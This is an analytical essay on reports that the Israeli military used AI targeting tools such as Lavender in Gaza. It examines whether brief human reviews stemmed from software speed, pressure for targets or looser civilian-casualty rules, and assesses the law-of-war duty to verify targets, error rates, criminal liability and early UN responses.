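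Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human intervention is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because people have little time and incomplete information. This is too broad, since a drone operator may see some simple facts, such as children appearing in the street, only at the last moment. The argument is more convincing for membership of an armed group, which nobody can see from the air.

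The reported safeguard closest to an independent check on membership is the requirement for intelligence gathered by people. According to the Washington Post, the military cut this requirement from two pieces of intelligence to one. If each piece was independent and would have exposed half of the errors, the change doubled the number of errors that got through, from 25 to 50 in every 1,000 marked people. Dropping the second piece made little difference, though, if both usually came from the same informant.

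## Was the haste due to the software or to the orders?

If about 22 officers could have spent half an hour on every target the air force struck, a lack of time does not explain why B. spent 20 seconds. The software may have produced names so quickly that people stopped examining them. Commanders may have demanded more targets than their staff could examine. Or the military may have loosened its rules so far that a closer look would rarely have stopped a strike.

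More than one of these explanations can be true. In *Israel’s calculated bombing of Gaza reveals mass murder intent*, a republished version of his November 2023 investigation, Abraham named both AI and looser limits on civilian deaths as likely causes of the destruction. But each explanation implies a different pattern. If the software's speed was enough to cause the haste, checks should have become short as soon as officers began using it. If demand was the cause, officers without such software should have hurried too. If the rules made checking pointless, officers should have skipped it even when they had time.

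### The speed of the software

According to the essay on human agency in +972 Magazine, generating targets rapidly makes it necessary to authorize them rapidly. Sariel relies on the same idea when he complains about the human bottleneck. But an officer who receives 1,000 new names can examine ten today and leave the other 990 for later, unless somebody has decided that the whole list is urgent.

The timing also counts against the software explanation. Abraham's sources said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool for about two weeks, and that officers adopted its lists automatically once the military allowed it. As far as anyone has reported, the program itself did not change at that point. B. remembered officers checking more at first and later relying on the machine, which fits the software explanation better because it describes trust growing with use. But by then the officers were working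 under a rule that did not require them to look at the raw intelligence.

Israeli reserve officers familiar with the tools told researchers that analysts were suspicious of a bare score and wanted to know the reasons for it. Developers won the analysts over by showing that a respected colleague had already looked at the target. An analyst who relies on that colleague may check as little as one who relies on a machine, but he is deferring to a person. One interviewee recalled that the military had rejected a proposal to send the highest-scoring targets straight to the aircraft.

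The software may also have weakened the later checks in a less obvious way. In the Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, a former senior military official said that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an AI system, which made it hard to evaluate. An internal audit had found that some Arabic-language tools failed to interpret key slang correctly. A commander who did not know that a program had interpreted a conversation would have no reason to check for such errors. Labelling these findings would have helped, so the weakness also came partly from how people organised the work.

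### The demand for targets

In the cabinet exchange that Ben Daniel retells, Netanyahu was told that the army lacked 5,000 approved targets. He reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and told the chief of staff to bring down buildings. The military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said in the early days of the war that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage".

Intelligence staff had little information to meet such a demand. In October 2026 four anonymous soldiers spoke to the newspaper Haaretz, and the Turkish state news agency Anadolu summarised their testimony in *İsrailli askerler, Gazze Şeridi'nde sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti*. One, whose job was to track Hamas leaders, said the military had known almost nothing about Hamas at field level and had to start locating its members practically from scratch in October 2023. He added that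 the military quickly loosened its criteria for classing someone as a terrorist. If it had few confirmed names and wanted thousands, it had to accept weaker evidence whether or not it used AI.

Soldiers described the same pressure in work that did not involve Lavender. In 2019, two years before the military first used Habsora in a war, soldiers in the new Targets Administrative Division complained that they were under pressure to skip in-depth examination. The most productive teams received days off. The reservist whom Goodfriend calls David said his superiors lowered their standards to show success, although people compiled his unit's lists. B. did work with Lavender, but he too remembered superiors shouting for more targets.

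The story about Netanyahu is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is a later account of a closed meeting, it concerns buildings more than people, and the exchange took place about 12 days before the military let officers adopt Lavender's lists. Nobody has traced an order from that meeting to B.'s operations room. In its replies about Lavender, the military addressed how an analyst must examine a target but not how many targets his superiors asked for.

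The demand for targets doesn't fully explain the haste either, since a commander who wanted both many targets and careful checks could have assigned more reviewers. The officer who defended the short checks thought a junior militant did not deserve the effort, and he did not complain that he lacked staff.

### How many civilian deaths the rules allowed

Two sources in Abraham's Lavender article said that during the first weeks of the war the military permitted officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant the software marked. They said it had previously allowed no civilian deaths in the assassination of a low-ranking militant. They also said that on several occasions it approved killing more than 100 civilians to assassinate a battalion or brigade commander.

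These numbers were limits on the deaths allowed in a single strike, not forecasts. If 15 people had died for each of the 37,000 marked people, the total would be 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population and far more than the war has killed. But a limit of 15 would seldom protect an ordinary family home. The house in the earlier example had ten residents, whom the software counted as five, and both numbers are well below the limit.

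The New York Times investigation of 26 December 2024 gave much firmer support to this part of the testimony than anyone has given to the 20 seconds. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets. As summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, it found that:

- Immediately after the October attack, an order gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of military targets when up to 20 civilians were at risk.
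- Officers could now attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside.
- The military removed a limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger in a day.
- On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.
- Estimates of civilian harm often came from a crude statistical model that relied mainly on phone use.
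- From November 2023, the military halved the number of civilians it could risk in an attack on a low-level target, though its rules remained far looser than before the war.

JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, a Jewish news agency's report on the same investigation, adds that the military struck targets based on less intelligence than in previous conflicts. Five senior officers described the mood with the slang phrase *harbu darbu*, meaning an attack without restraint, although some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. Soldiers quoted in ntv's *Beschlossen, alle Gebäude über dem Tunnel zu zerstören* (2026) also said the military accepted many civilian deaths even for targets of little military importance.

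Airwars, a London group that documents civilian harm, counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. The newspaper used this count, and Airwars repeats it on its web page *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. The count shows that strikes with high death tolls were common in the month when the rules changed, but not what commanders expected before each strike or how many of the dead were militants.

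The military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the rules of law". It also pointed out that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. In its April 2024 reply, quoted by Fortune, it said its strikes followed the rules of proportionality and precaution. On its web page about the tools, the IDF also rules out strikes "on a category basis".

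A numerical limit may determine which officer can approve a strike, while that officer still has to assess the particular house. The military official who answered the film *NAZA* suggested something similar, and the Times also described the order as giving authority to mid-ranking officers. RUSI notes that the United States used a comparable cut-off in Iraq and Afghanistan. But even if nobody treats such a limit as an instruction to kill, raising it removes a check, because some strikes that once had to go to a senior commander no longer do.

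Abraham's sources tied the permission to junior militants whom Lavender had marked, whereas the Times described a general order issued within hours of the October attack, about two weeks before officers were allowed to adopt Lavender's lists. The order therefore did not depend on approval to use the lists. Some people told the Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Slashdot, that automation had enabled the higher tolerance by making it easy to generate many targets. Commanders may have relaxed the rules partly because they knew what their tools could do, but the dates alone cannot show this.

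Under such rules, a closer review might have saved fewer civilians than a stricter limit on when to strike. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 homes, each containing the marked man and five civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 100 of the marked men were misidentified as militants, the strikes kill 5,100 civilians, including those 100 men. A perfect review would cancel the 100 mistaken strikes and save 600 people, or about 12 percent. A rule that the air force may attack junior militants only when they are alone would save all 5,000 bystanders even if no misidentifications were corrected, though the 100 men would remain in danger.

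The casualty rule therefore has a much larger effect on the total than the identity check, which may help explain why officers regarded the check as a formality. The check still matters, because 600 deaths in the example would serve no military purpose.

### Time saved, and how to spend it

In a commentary for RUSI, Noah Sylvia notes that the same software can make targeting faster or more careful. If a program cuts the search for evidence on one person from ten hours to one, an analyst can use the nine hours saved to test that evidence or to produce nine more targets. Sylvia argues that the military chose to produce more targets, using AI to "expand and expedite its target cycle".

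Sylvia considers how software could affect each stage of that cycle. Software that sorts large amounts of surveillance could give an analyst a fuller picture of a suspect. A high threshold for identifying targets would reduce mistaken identities, while a low one could make the campaign effectively indiscriminate. When planners choose a bomb, a program could quickly show them how many civilians each option would endanger, so they could pick a smaller weapon or cancel the strike. After the strike, analysts could record whom it killed and use the result to correct the model, but Sylvia saw no sign that the military was doing this.

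He thinks the short reviews probably resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure for numbers and tired analysts, but concludes that people alone are to blame for failures of accuracy. Given the quality of Israeli intelligence, he saw no reason to question the estimates of civilian deaths, and an earlier RUSI commentary called most of the civilian harm from air strikes "intentional and accounted for". The estimates now look doubtful, because The Times later reported that they often came from a crude model. If so, commanders knew less about the people in a house than he supposed, but they still chose to act on poor estimates.

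The military told the Washington Post that, "if anything", its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and raised accuracy. That could be true of each strike even if total harm rose. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, which works out to more than three times the daily pace of 2021. Civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by more than two-thirds to keep the daily toll the same, but the new rules allowed each strike to kill more civilians.

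### Why precise tools accompanied wide destruction

A military can score people one by one and still destroy whole neighbourhoods, partly because choosing a target precisely does not limit the damage from attacking it. Abraham's sources said the military preferred unguided bombs for junior militants. One explained that "you don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people". Officers also looked for these men at home because it was easier, and a bomb that destroys a home kills the family even if the software has identified the father correctly.

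One sociological explanation is that precise distinctions between targets made widespread bombing easier to justify. The Israeli air force documents its attacks and works within a legal framework that requires a recognised military target for each planned strike. On this view, the military needed thousands of separate justifications to bomb on a very large scale within that framework, and people could not write them fast enough. Software could supply a different reason for each person or building, such as one man's phone contacts or another's movements, but they were all then treated the same way. The argument does not depend on errors, because a perfectly accurate system could serve the same purpose.

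Ben Daniel applies this reasoning to human approval, arguing that when officers can approve thousands of targets in seconds, a signature on each strike reveals "remarkably little about who is being killed, why, or on what scale". If commanders approve 500 strikes, each expected to kill ten civilians, under a limit of 20 per strike, every strike is within the rules, but the expected total is 5,000 civilian deaths, which nobody has had to approve. Under the daily limit that the Times described, somebody had to consider the total. The removal of that limit supports his argument better than any evidence about the software's speed.

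He overstates the case when he writes that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. The air force had struck 1,500 targets within two days, and by the military's count almost half of the targets hit in the first five days were high-rises and other "power targets". He himself reports that the prime minister was willing to do without targets. Human Rights Watch found it impossible to document when and where the military used the tools, so outsiders cannot say how many deaths to attribute to them.

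By contrast, Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, an American blog post from April 2024, called the AI "a distraction". Its author was appalled by the killing and uneasy about bombing the homes of junior fighters. But he argued that people had decided to attack militants at home and accept many civilian deaths, and would have made the same calculation if human analysts had done the work. He presumed that the most senior commanders and ministers had approved the policy.

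Several critics of Israel agree with him about responsibility. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 Magazine that how the military uses the systems comes down to "human decisions". The technology journalist Brian Merchant gave AI a larger role, saying that it offers militaries a rationale for being more violent and more careless. His view is more convincing than calling AI a distraction. People set the casualty limit, but working by hand, they could not have named tens of thousands of targets within weeks.

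The decisions that mattered most were also made without any particular target in mind. Someone who lowers a threshold or raises a casualty limit affects thousands of people without considering any of them individually, and leaves little for the officer who later spends 20 seconds on a name to decide. A veteran quoted in London Review of Books' *Kill Lists* called setting the parameters for an algorithm's permitted civilian deaths "the ultimate abdication of responsibility".

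### The same orders without Lavender, and Lavender with stricter orders

Without Lavender, the order allowing 20 civilian deaths would still have been in force, Habsora would still have suggested buildings, and units like David's would still have compiled lists by hand. The air force would probably have bombed nearly as heavily in the first two weeks. After that, it would have run short of junior militants to attack at home. Even at Mimran's faster rate for manual work, 1,000 officers would have taken about six years to produce 37,000 targets. They could have worked much faster by lowering their standards, and commanders might have ordered more attacks on buildings to compensate. The total destruction might have been nearly as great, but strikes on homes that a program had linked to a man's phone would have killed fewer families.

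If officers had used Lavender under the pre-war rules, they would have had the same 37,000 names but no permission to bomb most of those men at home. They could have used the scores to decide whom to investigate first. False positives would still have occurred, but they would have led to unnecessary investigations much more often than to bombed houses.

Later events in the war offer a rough test of this second case. The military halved its limit for low-level targets in November 2023, and according to Abraham's sources, the mass bombing of junior militants at home had ended by April 2024. Sylvia attributes the slower rate of civilian deaths mainly to international pressure. Nobody has reported that the military withdrew Lavender. But by April 2024 most homes were damaged or destroyed and most families had moved, so stricter orders were not the only change.

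Within a month in the summer of 2026, the Israeli military made approval of strikes harder and then partly easier again, apparently without changing any software. On 4 August, according to Israel National News' *Dramatic change in Gaza strike policy* (2026), it began to require approval from the highest echelon for every targeted killing in Gaza. Ynet's *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage* describes this as a major shift from routinely carrying out frequent strikes when intelligence offered an opportunity, although troops under threat could still fire without asking. Such a rule deliberately restores the bottleneck that Sariel wanted to remove, because a few senior people can consider only so many cases. Three weeks later, according to Shoval's *Israel changes targeted-killing policy against Hamas in Gaza* (2026), the military allowed its Southern Command to approve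 strikes on people launching kites from Gaza and those directing them. None of these reports mentions Lavender, and the fighting was very different from that of October 2023.

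## Does the law of war allow approval in seconds?

The Israeli military can change who must approve a strike, as it did in the summer of 2026, but it cannot lower the minimum that the law of war sets for checking a target. The law defines that minimum by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information he had or could have obtained, not by a number of seconds. If the reports are accurate and only the target's sex was checked, the check fell well short of this standard. The procedure the military describes would meet it, as long as somebody really examines whether the target is a militant.

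### The rules and where they come from

The fullest written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel has never joined it. Israel is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, but they mainly protect people already in an enemy's hands, such as prisoners, and contain little on choosing targets. Most of Israel's duties here therefore come from customary law, the rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law.

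| Rule | Written source in Protocol I | How it binds Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | Custom |
| Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Article 50(1) | Custom at most; states disagree about its scope |
| Choose means and methods of attack that minimise civilian harm | Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | Custom |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Custom |

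Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary law, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, also treats it as customary law in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He adds that Israel accepts that the Protocol's definition of a military objective, in Article 52(2), accurately states customary law.

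The doubt rule's status as customary law is less settled than that of the duty to verify, especially in wars against armed groups, although Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots both invoke the rule without qualification. Its unsettled status matters less than it may seem, because an attacker may not attack a man without reasonable grounds to believe he is a militant, whether or not a formal presumption protects him.

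The type of war also affects who counts as a target. The Lieber Institute's *Why Yahya Sinwar Was Not Hors de Combat* (2024) treats the war with Hamas as a conflict between a state and an armed group, a classification it describes as open to reasonable disagreement. On that view, the military may attack a man only while he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. The post calls the question of membership "complicated and fact-intensive" even for Sinwar, who led Hamas. The same difficulty arises with a policeman on the payroll of Hamas, which has several branches, and intelligence officers know far less about him than about Sinwar.

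The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life and privacy, does bind Israel. Human Rights Watch relies on it to challenge the surveillance behind the tools. However, Israel hesitates to accept that human rights law applies alongside the law of war, as Mimran and three co-authors note in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024).

### Why the law sets no minimum time

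The states that drafted the Protocol generally understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, which may be slower operations, extra staff or militants who escape. This weighing is unusual, because a state cannot use military drawbacks to excuse a deliberate attack on civilians. He notes that an attack under Article 57 must still meet the basic duty to distinguish civilians from fighters.

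*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Mimran and Dahan, 2024) describes the legal standard as that of the reasonable military commander. Schmitt writes of "reasonable grounds to believe" that a person or object is a lawful target. Under either standard, a mistake discovered after the attack does not prove that the decision was unlawful, nor does hitting a lawful target by luck excuse a careless decision.

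The time a reasonable officer needs depends on the target. Schmitt contrasts a rocket launcher, which an officer may verify very quickly, with a suspected fighter who is not currently fighting, whose status takes far more effort to verify. A man asleep at home, whom a program has marked because of his phone contacts, is close to the second case.

Officers cannot make a decision reasonable by choosing not to look at evidence they already have. Wolf quotes a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing. The committee wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. A commander who tells his officers they don't have to open the raw intelligence is therefore responsible for what they would have found there.

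### A marked man, checked only for sex

Suppose Lavender marks a man as a junior militant. An officer hears a male voice on the man's phone and approves him as a target. The tracking software then shows him at home, and the air force bombs the house that night.

The officer first needs a lawful definition of a militant. If the list includes civil defence workers because the term "Hamas operative" has been stretched to cover them, a strike on one of them is unlawful even if the software identified him correctly, unless he has another role that makes him a lawful target. Spending half an hour on his file will not prevent this mistake if the officer applies the same definition.

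The officer then needs grounds to believe that this particular man fits the definition. The officer's evidence is a score and a male voice. Wolf treats checking the target's sex as a real precaution because it uses a fact that the software has not yet used. Its value depends on how many mistakes it removes, which was only ten in every hundred under the assumptions used earlier. Article 57 requires every feasible precaution, so taking an easy one does not excuse omitting a better one.

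On the reported facts, better checks were feasible. The raw intelligence existed, the air force sometimes struck hours after an alert, and about 22 officers could have given every target half an hour. The military could reply that it needed those officers elsewhere and that some militants would have escaped in the meantime. But the officers who defended the short checks argued that junior militants were unimportant. If a militant is too unimportant to justify a half-hour check, the military also loses little by delaying the attack until someone has read his file.

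The officer must also establish that the man with the phone is the man on the list. Wolf argues that the duty to verify also covers this step, because careless identification could otherwise undo a careful legal decision about the target. He cites NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which it had mistaken for another building. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data insufficient by itself, since people in a war zone often change numbers and devices.

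Finally, somebody must judge whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the Red Cross's wording of the rule, as quoted by Mines Action Canada, a campaign group. The military advantage varies from one target to the next, so a standing permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians for any junior militant cannot replace the assessment. The rule does allow a casualty threshold that only determines which officer must make the assessment.

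Uncertainty about the target should also reduce the advantage a commander expects. If there is a 90 percent chance that the man is a militant and an 80 percent chance that he is at home, and the two are independent, the bomb has only a 72 percent chance of hitting a militant. His wife and children may be in the house either way. A commander who counts the full value of killing a militant overstates the expected advantage by almost 40 percent.

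The law does not forbid attacking a militant in a family home, but Wolf observes that choosing the home would appear to increase civilian harm, and planners must take feasible steps to reduce that harm. They would have to explain why they could not attack the man somewhere else.

On these facts, the strike breaches the duty to verify, even if the man turns out to be a militant.

The result changes if the military followed its published procedure. The duty applies to everyone who plans or decides on the attack, so one person's 20-second approval can be lawful if the others have done the necessary work. But at least one of them must have considered evidence of the man's membership.

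### The case that the practice was unlawful

Human Rights Watch could not document how officers used the tools, so its conclusion is conditional. It says that if officers acted on the tools' recommendations "without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information", as journalists have reported, and the attacks harmed civilians, Israeli forces violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes.

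Part of its argument applies however long approval takes. It argues that by scoring a whole population for suspicion, the military creates a presumption that some people are targets, although the law presumes that they are civilians. In *Gaza*, a September 2024 press release, the organisation says that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation.

This part of the argument is strongest when a high score alone is enough to make someone a target. An analyst who uses the score only to decide whom to investigate, and treats each person as a civilian until there is evidence to the contrary, still applies the legal presumption.

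Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a 20-second check of a target's sex cannot comply with the principle of distinction "under any circumstances", even if officers used it only occasionally. This is right if nobody else examined the man's status, but too broad if a colleague did so before or after the check. Her second argument is harder to answer. There was no mechanism for detecting wrongly marked men, which in her view suggests that military personnel knew of the risk and accepted it. She argues that continuing to use a flawed system without safeguards was unlawful if civilian deaths were foreseeable.

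Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, make the broadest legal criticism. They published their study *Automating civilian harm* in June 2026 and discussed it in September with the German website netzpolitik.org. According to the introduction to that interview, *‘Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system’* (2026), they argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. The German version, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), reports that they want militaries to shut down such systems immediately.

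Woodcock says that everyone who scores above the threshold becomes a target. If so, the main legal fault occurs before a reviewer opens any file. Whoever sets the threshold selects people by resemblance and can expect some of them to be civilians. Longer reviews would then reduce the harm but not remove its source.

Much depends on whether a high score makes someone a target, as Woodcock's word "becomes" implies. Abraham's sources also said a high score was nearly enough, but the military says that an entry in Lavender cannot make anyone a target. Woodcock says the military described Lavender as an advanced system for tracking down and targeting militants, but in its published accounts the military calls it a database. If the military's account is correct, a threshold only produces a list of people to investigate, which does not in itself violate the rules on targeting.

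In the summary of a June 2026 talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak says the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. This claim about purpose needs more evidence than a claim about effects would. An officer who accepts that one marked man in ten may be a civilian shows indifference to those men. That indifference is a serious matter in law, but it does not prove that he wanted them dead.

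### The case that such tools can be lawful

Schmitt finds nothing inherently unlawful in Lavender or Habsora. A modern military collects more information than people can sort, and officers attack the wrong targets partly because they overlook relevant intelligence or rely on old reports. Software that gathers everything known about a person helps with both problems and leaves analysts more time for judgment. Schmitt even considers it arguable that a military with such tools would sometimes breach its duty to take precautions by not using them. Verfassungsblog (2024), a German constitutional law website, carries a similar argument that software could flag protected civilian buildings faster and more accurately than officers can.

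Schmitt's view depends on the investigation starting with evidence about one man, to which the software adds more. In his example, the military intercepts a call from a suspect's phone about a future rocket attack. An analyst who must decide whether the suspect is a lawful target then uses Lavender to retrieve everything the military has on him. In Abraham's account, the investigation began with a name from Lavender, and the officer confirmed only that the target was male.

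Schmitt also assumes that Lavender does not suggest kill lists, that a more senior intelligence officer checks the analyst's conclusion, and that others then decide whether to attack. He writes that the software has no predictive function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join an armed group in future. The dispute about the colonel's lecture was instead over whether software estimates who belongs to one now.

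He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the military uses the tools, and relies on media reports, explanations of the systems, his own experience and conversations with targeting experts. He thinks criticism of the 20 seconds isolates one step from a longer process. But he calls the +972 accounts, taken at face value, "exceptionally troubling", and says the same of reports that analysts accept whatever the software produces. He defends the tool and the official procedure, but not the practice that B. described.

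Mimran and Dahan take a similar position. They call the reported 20-second check "alarming" if accurate, but defend the practice by pointing to the review that follows in a target room, where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers consider the proposal. In a later article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, Mimran writes that these experts verify "the factual assertions made" as well as the lawfulness of the attack. The practice was probably lawful in this respect if they checked the evidence that each man targeted as a junior militant was one, but the defence fails if they took that as given and examined only the choice of bomb and the risk to neighbours.

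Mimran and Dahan say that approval by another authority and an examination in the target room should be compulsory "without exceptions". By that standard, permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically would be unacceptable if it also shortened the later reviews.

They add that Israel should have reviewed the legality of such tools before using them. Article 36 of the Protocol requires such reviews for new weapons and means of warfare, but Israel is not a party, and it is doubtful that the article is customary law. A review might have approved Lavender anyway, since a database that supports decisions breaks no specific prohibition. The Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes the events in Gaza as a failure to follow fundamental duties rather than a straightforward breach of Article 36.

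### Does a ten percent error rate put everyone in doubt?

Officers knew from the early sample that about one marked person in ten had been marked by mistake. If the slightest doubt protected a person from attack, nobody on the list could be a lawful target, but neither could most enemy soldiers. Wolf points out that a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces. His uniform is only a sign of membership, though usually a very reliable one. Changing phones often is a much weaker sign, but several weak signs can be convincing together. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 90 percent of people who show all ten of the features a program looks for are militants, compared with only 75 or 80 percent of those who show nine.

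The doubt rule concerns a person's status, so an officer has to apply it person by person. The error rate is still relevant because it is part of what he knows about everyone on the list. For example, two men's files may have the same score but contain different evidence. If one includes an intercepted call in which the man discusses orders from his unit commander, the general error rate hardly matters for him. If the other contains only a note that the voice is male, the error rate is still the best available estimate of the chance that this man is a civilian, and the officer's check has barely lowered it.

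When an AI system has a known error rate, officers need evidence about each person it marks. Until they have looked for that evidence, they have not resolved the doubt about any of them. The error rate does not, however, make every marked person immune from attack.

An attack on ten people, nine of them militants, can fairly be described as an attack with one expected civilian death if all ten are in one room, because the commander is attacking militants who are certainly there. If the ten are in separate homes, one of the bombs falls on a house with no militant in it, and the civilian is himself the target. A favourable average over the ten strikes does not make that strike useful.

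No treaty gives a percentage at which doubt becomes too great. Wolf suggests that an extremely high rate of false positives could make the whole method indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if reviewers do not correct it. Below that level, the rate helps determine which precautions are feasible. A measure that halves the errors spares 100 people in every 1,000 if the error rate is 20 percent, but only five if it is 1 percent. At Lavender's reported 10 percent, it would spare 50, along with the families who live with them, which can justify a considerable military disadvantage.

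Wolf regards measuring the error rate as a precaution in itself. On that view, the early sample counts in the military's favour, but only for the threshold in use when it was taken.

### Who could be responsible, and what a court would need to prove

Schmitt reminds Israel that a state is responsible for what its soldiers do in their official role, even when they exceed their orders. A court could therefore find that Israel failed in its duty to verify targets without finding any officer guilty. This is one reason some lawyers concentrate on states. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) accepts that some military AI may complicate individual responsibility, and examines state responsibility instead.

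Criminal cases are harder to prove. Failing to take precautions violates the law of war, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not list it as a separate crime. The closest crime it lists is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Under the Statute's general rule, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, meaning that the accused knowingly took an unjustified risk. Elliott wrote in Opinio Juris that killing someone solely on the output of a crude model would be "reckless and undeniably criminal". "Reckless" fits the reported facts better than "criminal", because recklessness may not be enough for a conviction at the ICC.

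At an error rate of 10 percent, an analyst such as B. could correctly say that each man he approved was probably a militant. But over 36 approvals, the chance of at least one mistake is about 98 percent, if the errors are independent. He may therefore have known with near certainty that he would eventually approve a civilian, without knowing which man it would be. A prosecutor could argue that this counts as knowledge. The defence could answer that every officer in a long war expects some mistakes, and that expecting them differs from aiming at civilians. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if B. had noticed signs that a particular man was a civilian and approved him anyway. An order from above would not automatically excuse him.

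The commander who authorised the strike may have known less. If he read in the file that intelligence had confirmed a militant, and had no reason to doubt it, he could reasonably rely on his staff. That would change if he knew that "confirmed" meant only that somebody had heard a man's voice. Prosecutors would need the file and evidence of what he understood about the procedure.

The people who allowed officers to adopt the lists, or who lowered the threshold, are in a different position because they made decisions about thousands of cases at once. With 37,000 names and an error rate near 10 percent, they could be practically certain that the list included civilians. They also had the authority to order better checks. The main questions would be whether they knew that no one re-examined membership at the later stages, and whether anyone had warned them about mistakes.

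Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can also be liable for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. There may be no crime if every analyst believed that the procedure was lawful and that his targets were militants. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander was himself guilty, for example because he ordered attacks that he knew would be directed at civilians.

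*Beyond the Headlines*, by Mimran and others, calls accountability for battlefield mistakes "virtually nonexistent", with or without advanced technology, and expects software that cannot explain its results to make investigations even harder. But investigators looking into the 20-second checks could still ask an officer what evidence he looked at before he approved a name, even if they did not understand the algorithm.

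International bodies have so far addressed the subject in more general terms. In November 2024, a United Nations special committee on Israeli practices criticised the military's use of AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight, saying it showed disregard for the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch cites the International Court of Justice's July 2024 finding of discrimination against Palestinians as a reason to expect bias in the tools, but that opinion concerned Israel's policies in the occupied territories, not how its officers approve targets. Neither the committee nor the court tries individuals, so neither could decide whether an officer had the knowledge required for a conviction.

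## How were the reports used in debates on rules for military AI?

UN officials and campaigners cited the reports from Gaza soon after publication, mainly to argue that people must keep control over decisions to kill. Campaigners hoped to influence treaty talks, but those talks concern weapons that attack without further human approval, while a person is supposed to approve each target Lavender generates. The talks ended in November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules.

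### The first official reactions

Two days after the Lavender reports appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza* that he was "deeply troubled" by reports that the Israeli bombing campaign used AI to identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas. He added that no part of a decision about the lives of whole families should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms". Taken literally, this would rule out far more than 20-second checks. It would also rule out using a software score only to decide whom an analyst investigates first, because the software would still have a part in the decision.

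Guterres did not name Lavender or mention how long officers spent on a target. In *UN chief ‘deeply troubled’ by reports Israel using AI* (2024), published by the Jamaica Observer, the news agency AFP introduced his statement by saying that Israel had in some cases used AI with as little as 20 seconds of human oversight. Guterres was reacting to press reports, and B. remained the only source for the figure, but a reader could easily take it for a UN finding.

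In the same remarks, Guterres called for independent investigations and changes to Israeli military procedures after a strike killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen. When a journalist asked how the UN could help, he said an investigation could work only if the Israeli authorities cooperated.

On 15 April five independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council named Habsora, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", and said that, "if proven true", the use of these tools together with "lowered human due diligence" helped explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. Such experts are unpaid and do not speak for the UN. On reparations, the five said that Israel and the countries that had supported the war with weapons or money bore responsibility for rebuilding Gaza. They did not propose a rule on military AI.

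To support their point about AI, the experts said that more than 15,000 people, almost half of all the civilians killed by the time of their statement, had died in the first six weeks of the war, when the military seemed to rely largely on AI to select targets. This is weak evidence about Lavender, which Abraham said was only an auxiliary tool for about the first two of those weeks. The experts also seem to have counted everyone killed as a civilian, since 15,000 is almost half of the 33,000 total deaths they gave.

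The United States was more cautious. John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, told CNN that Washington was looking into the report but had not verified it, according to a Reuters item in the newspaper Dawn. Abraham's sources said the military had by then stopped bombing large numbers of junior militants in their homes, partly because of American pressure. If they are right, that change came before the reports and was not caused by them.

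### Why talks about weapons left Lavender out

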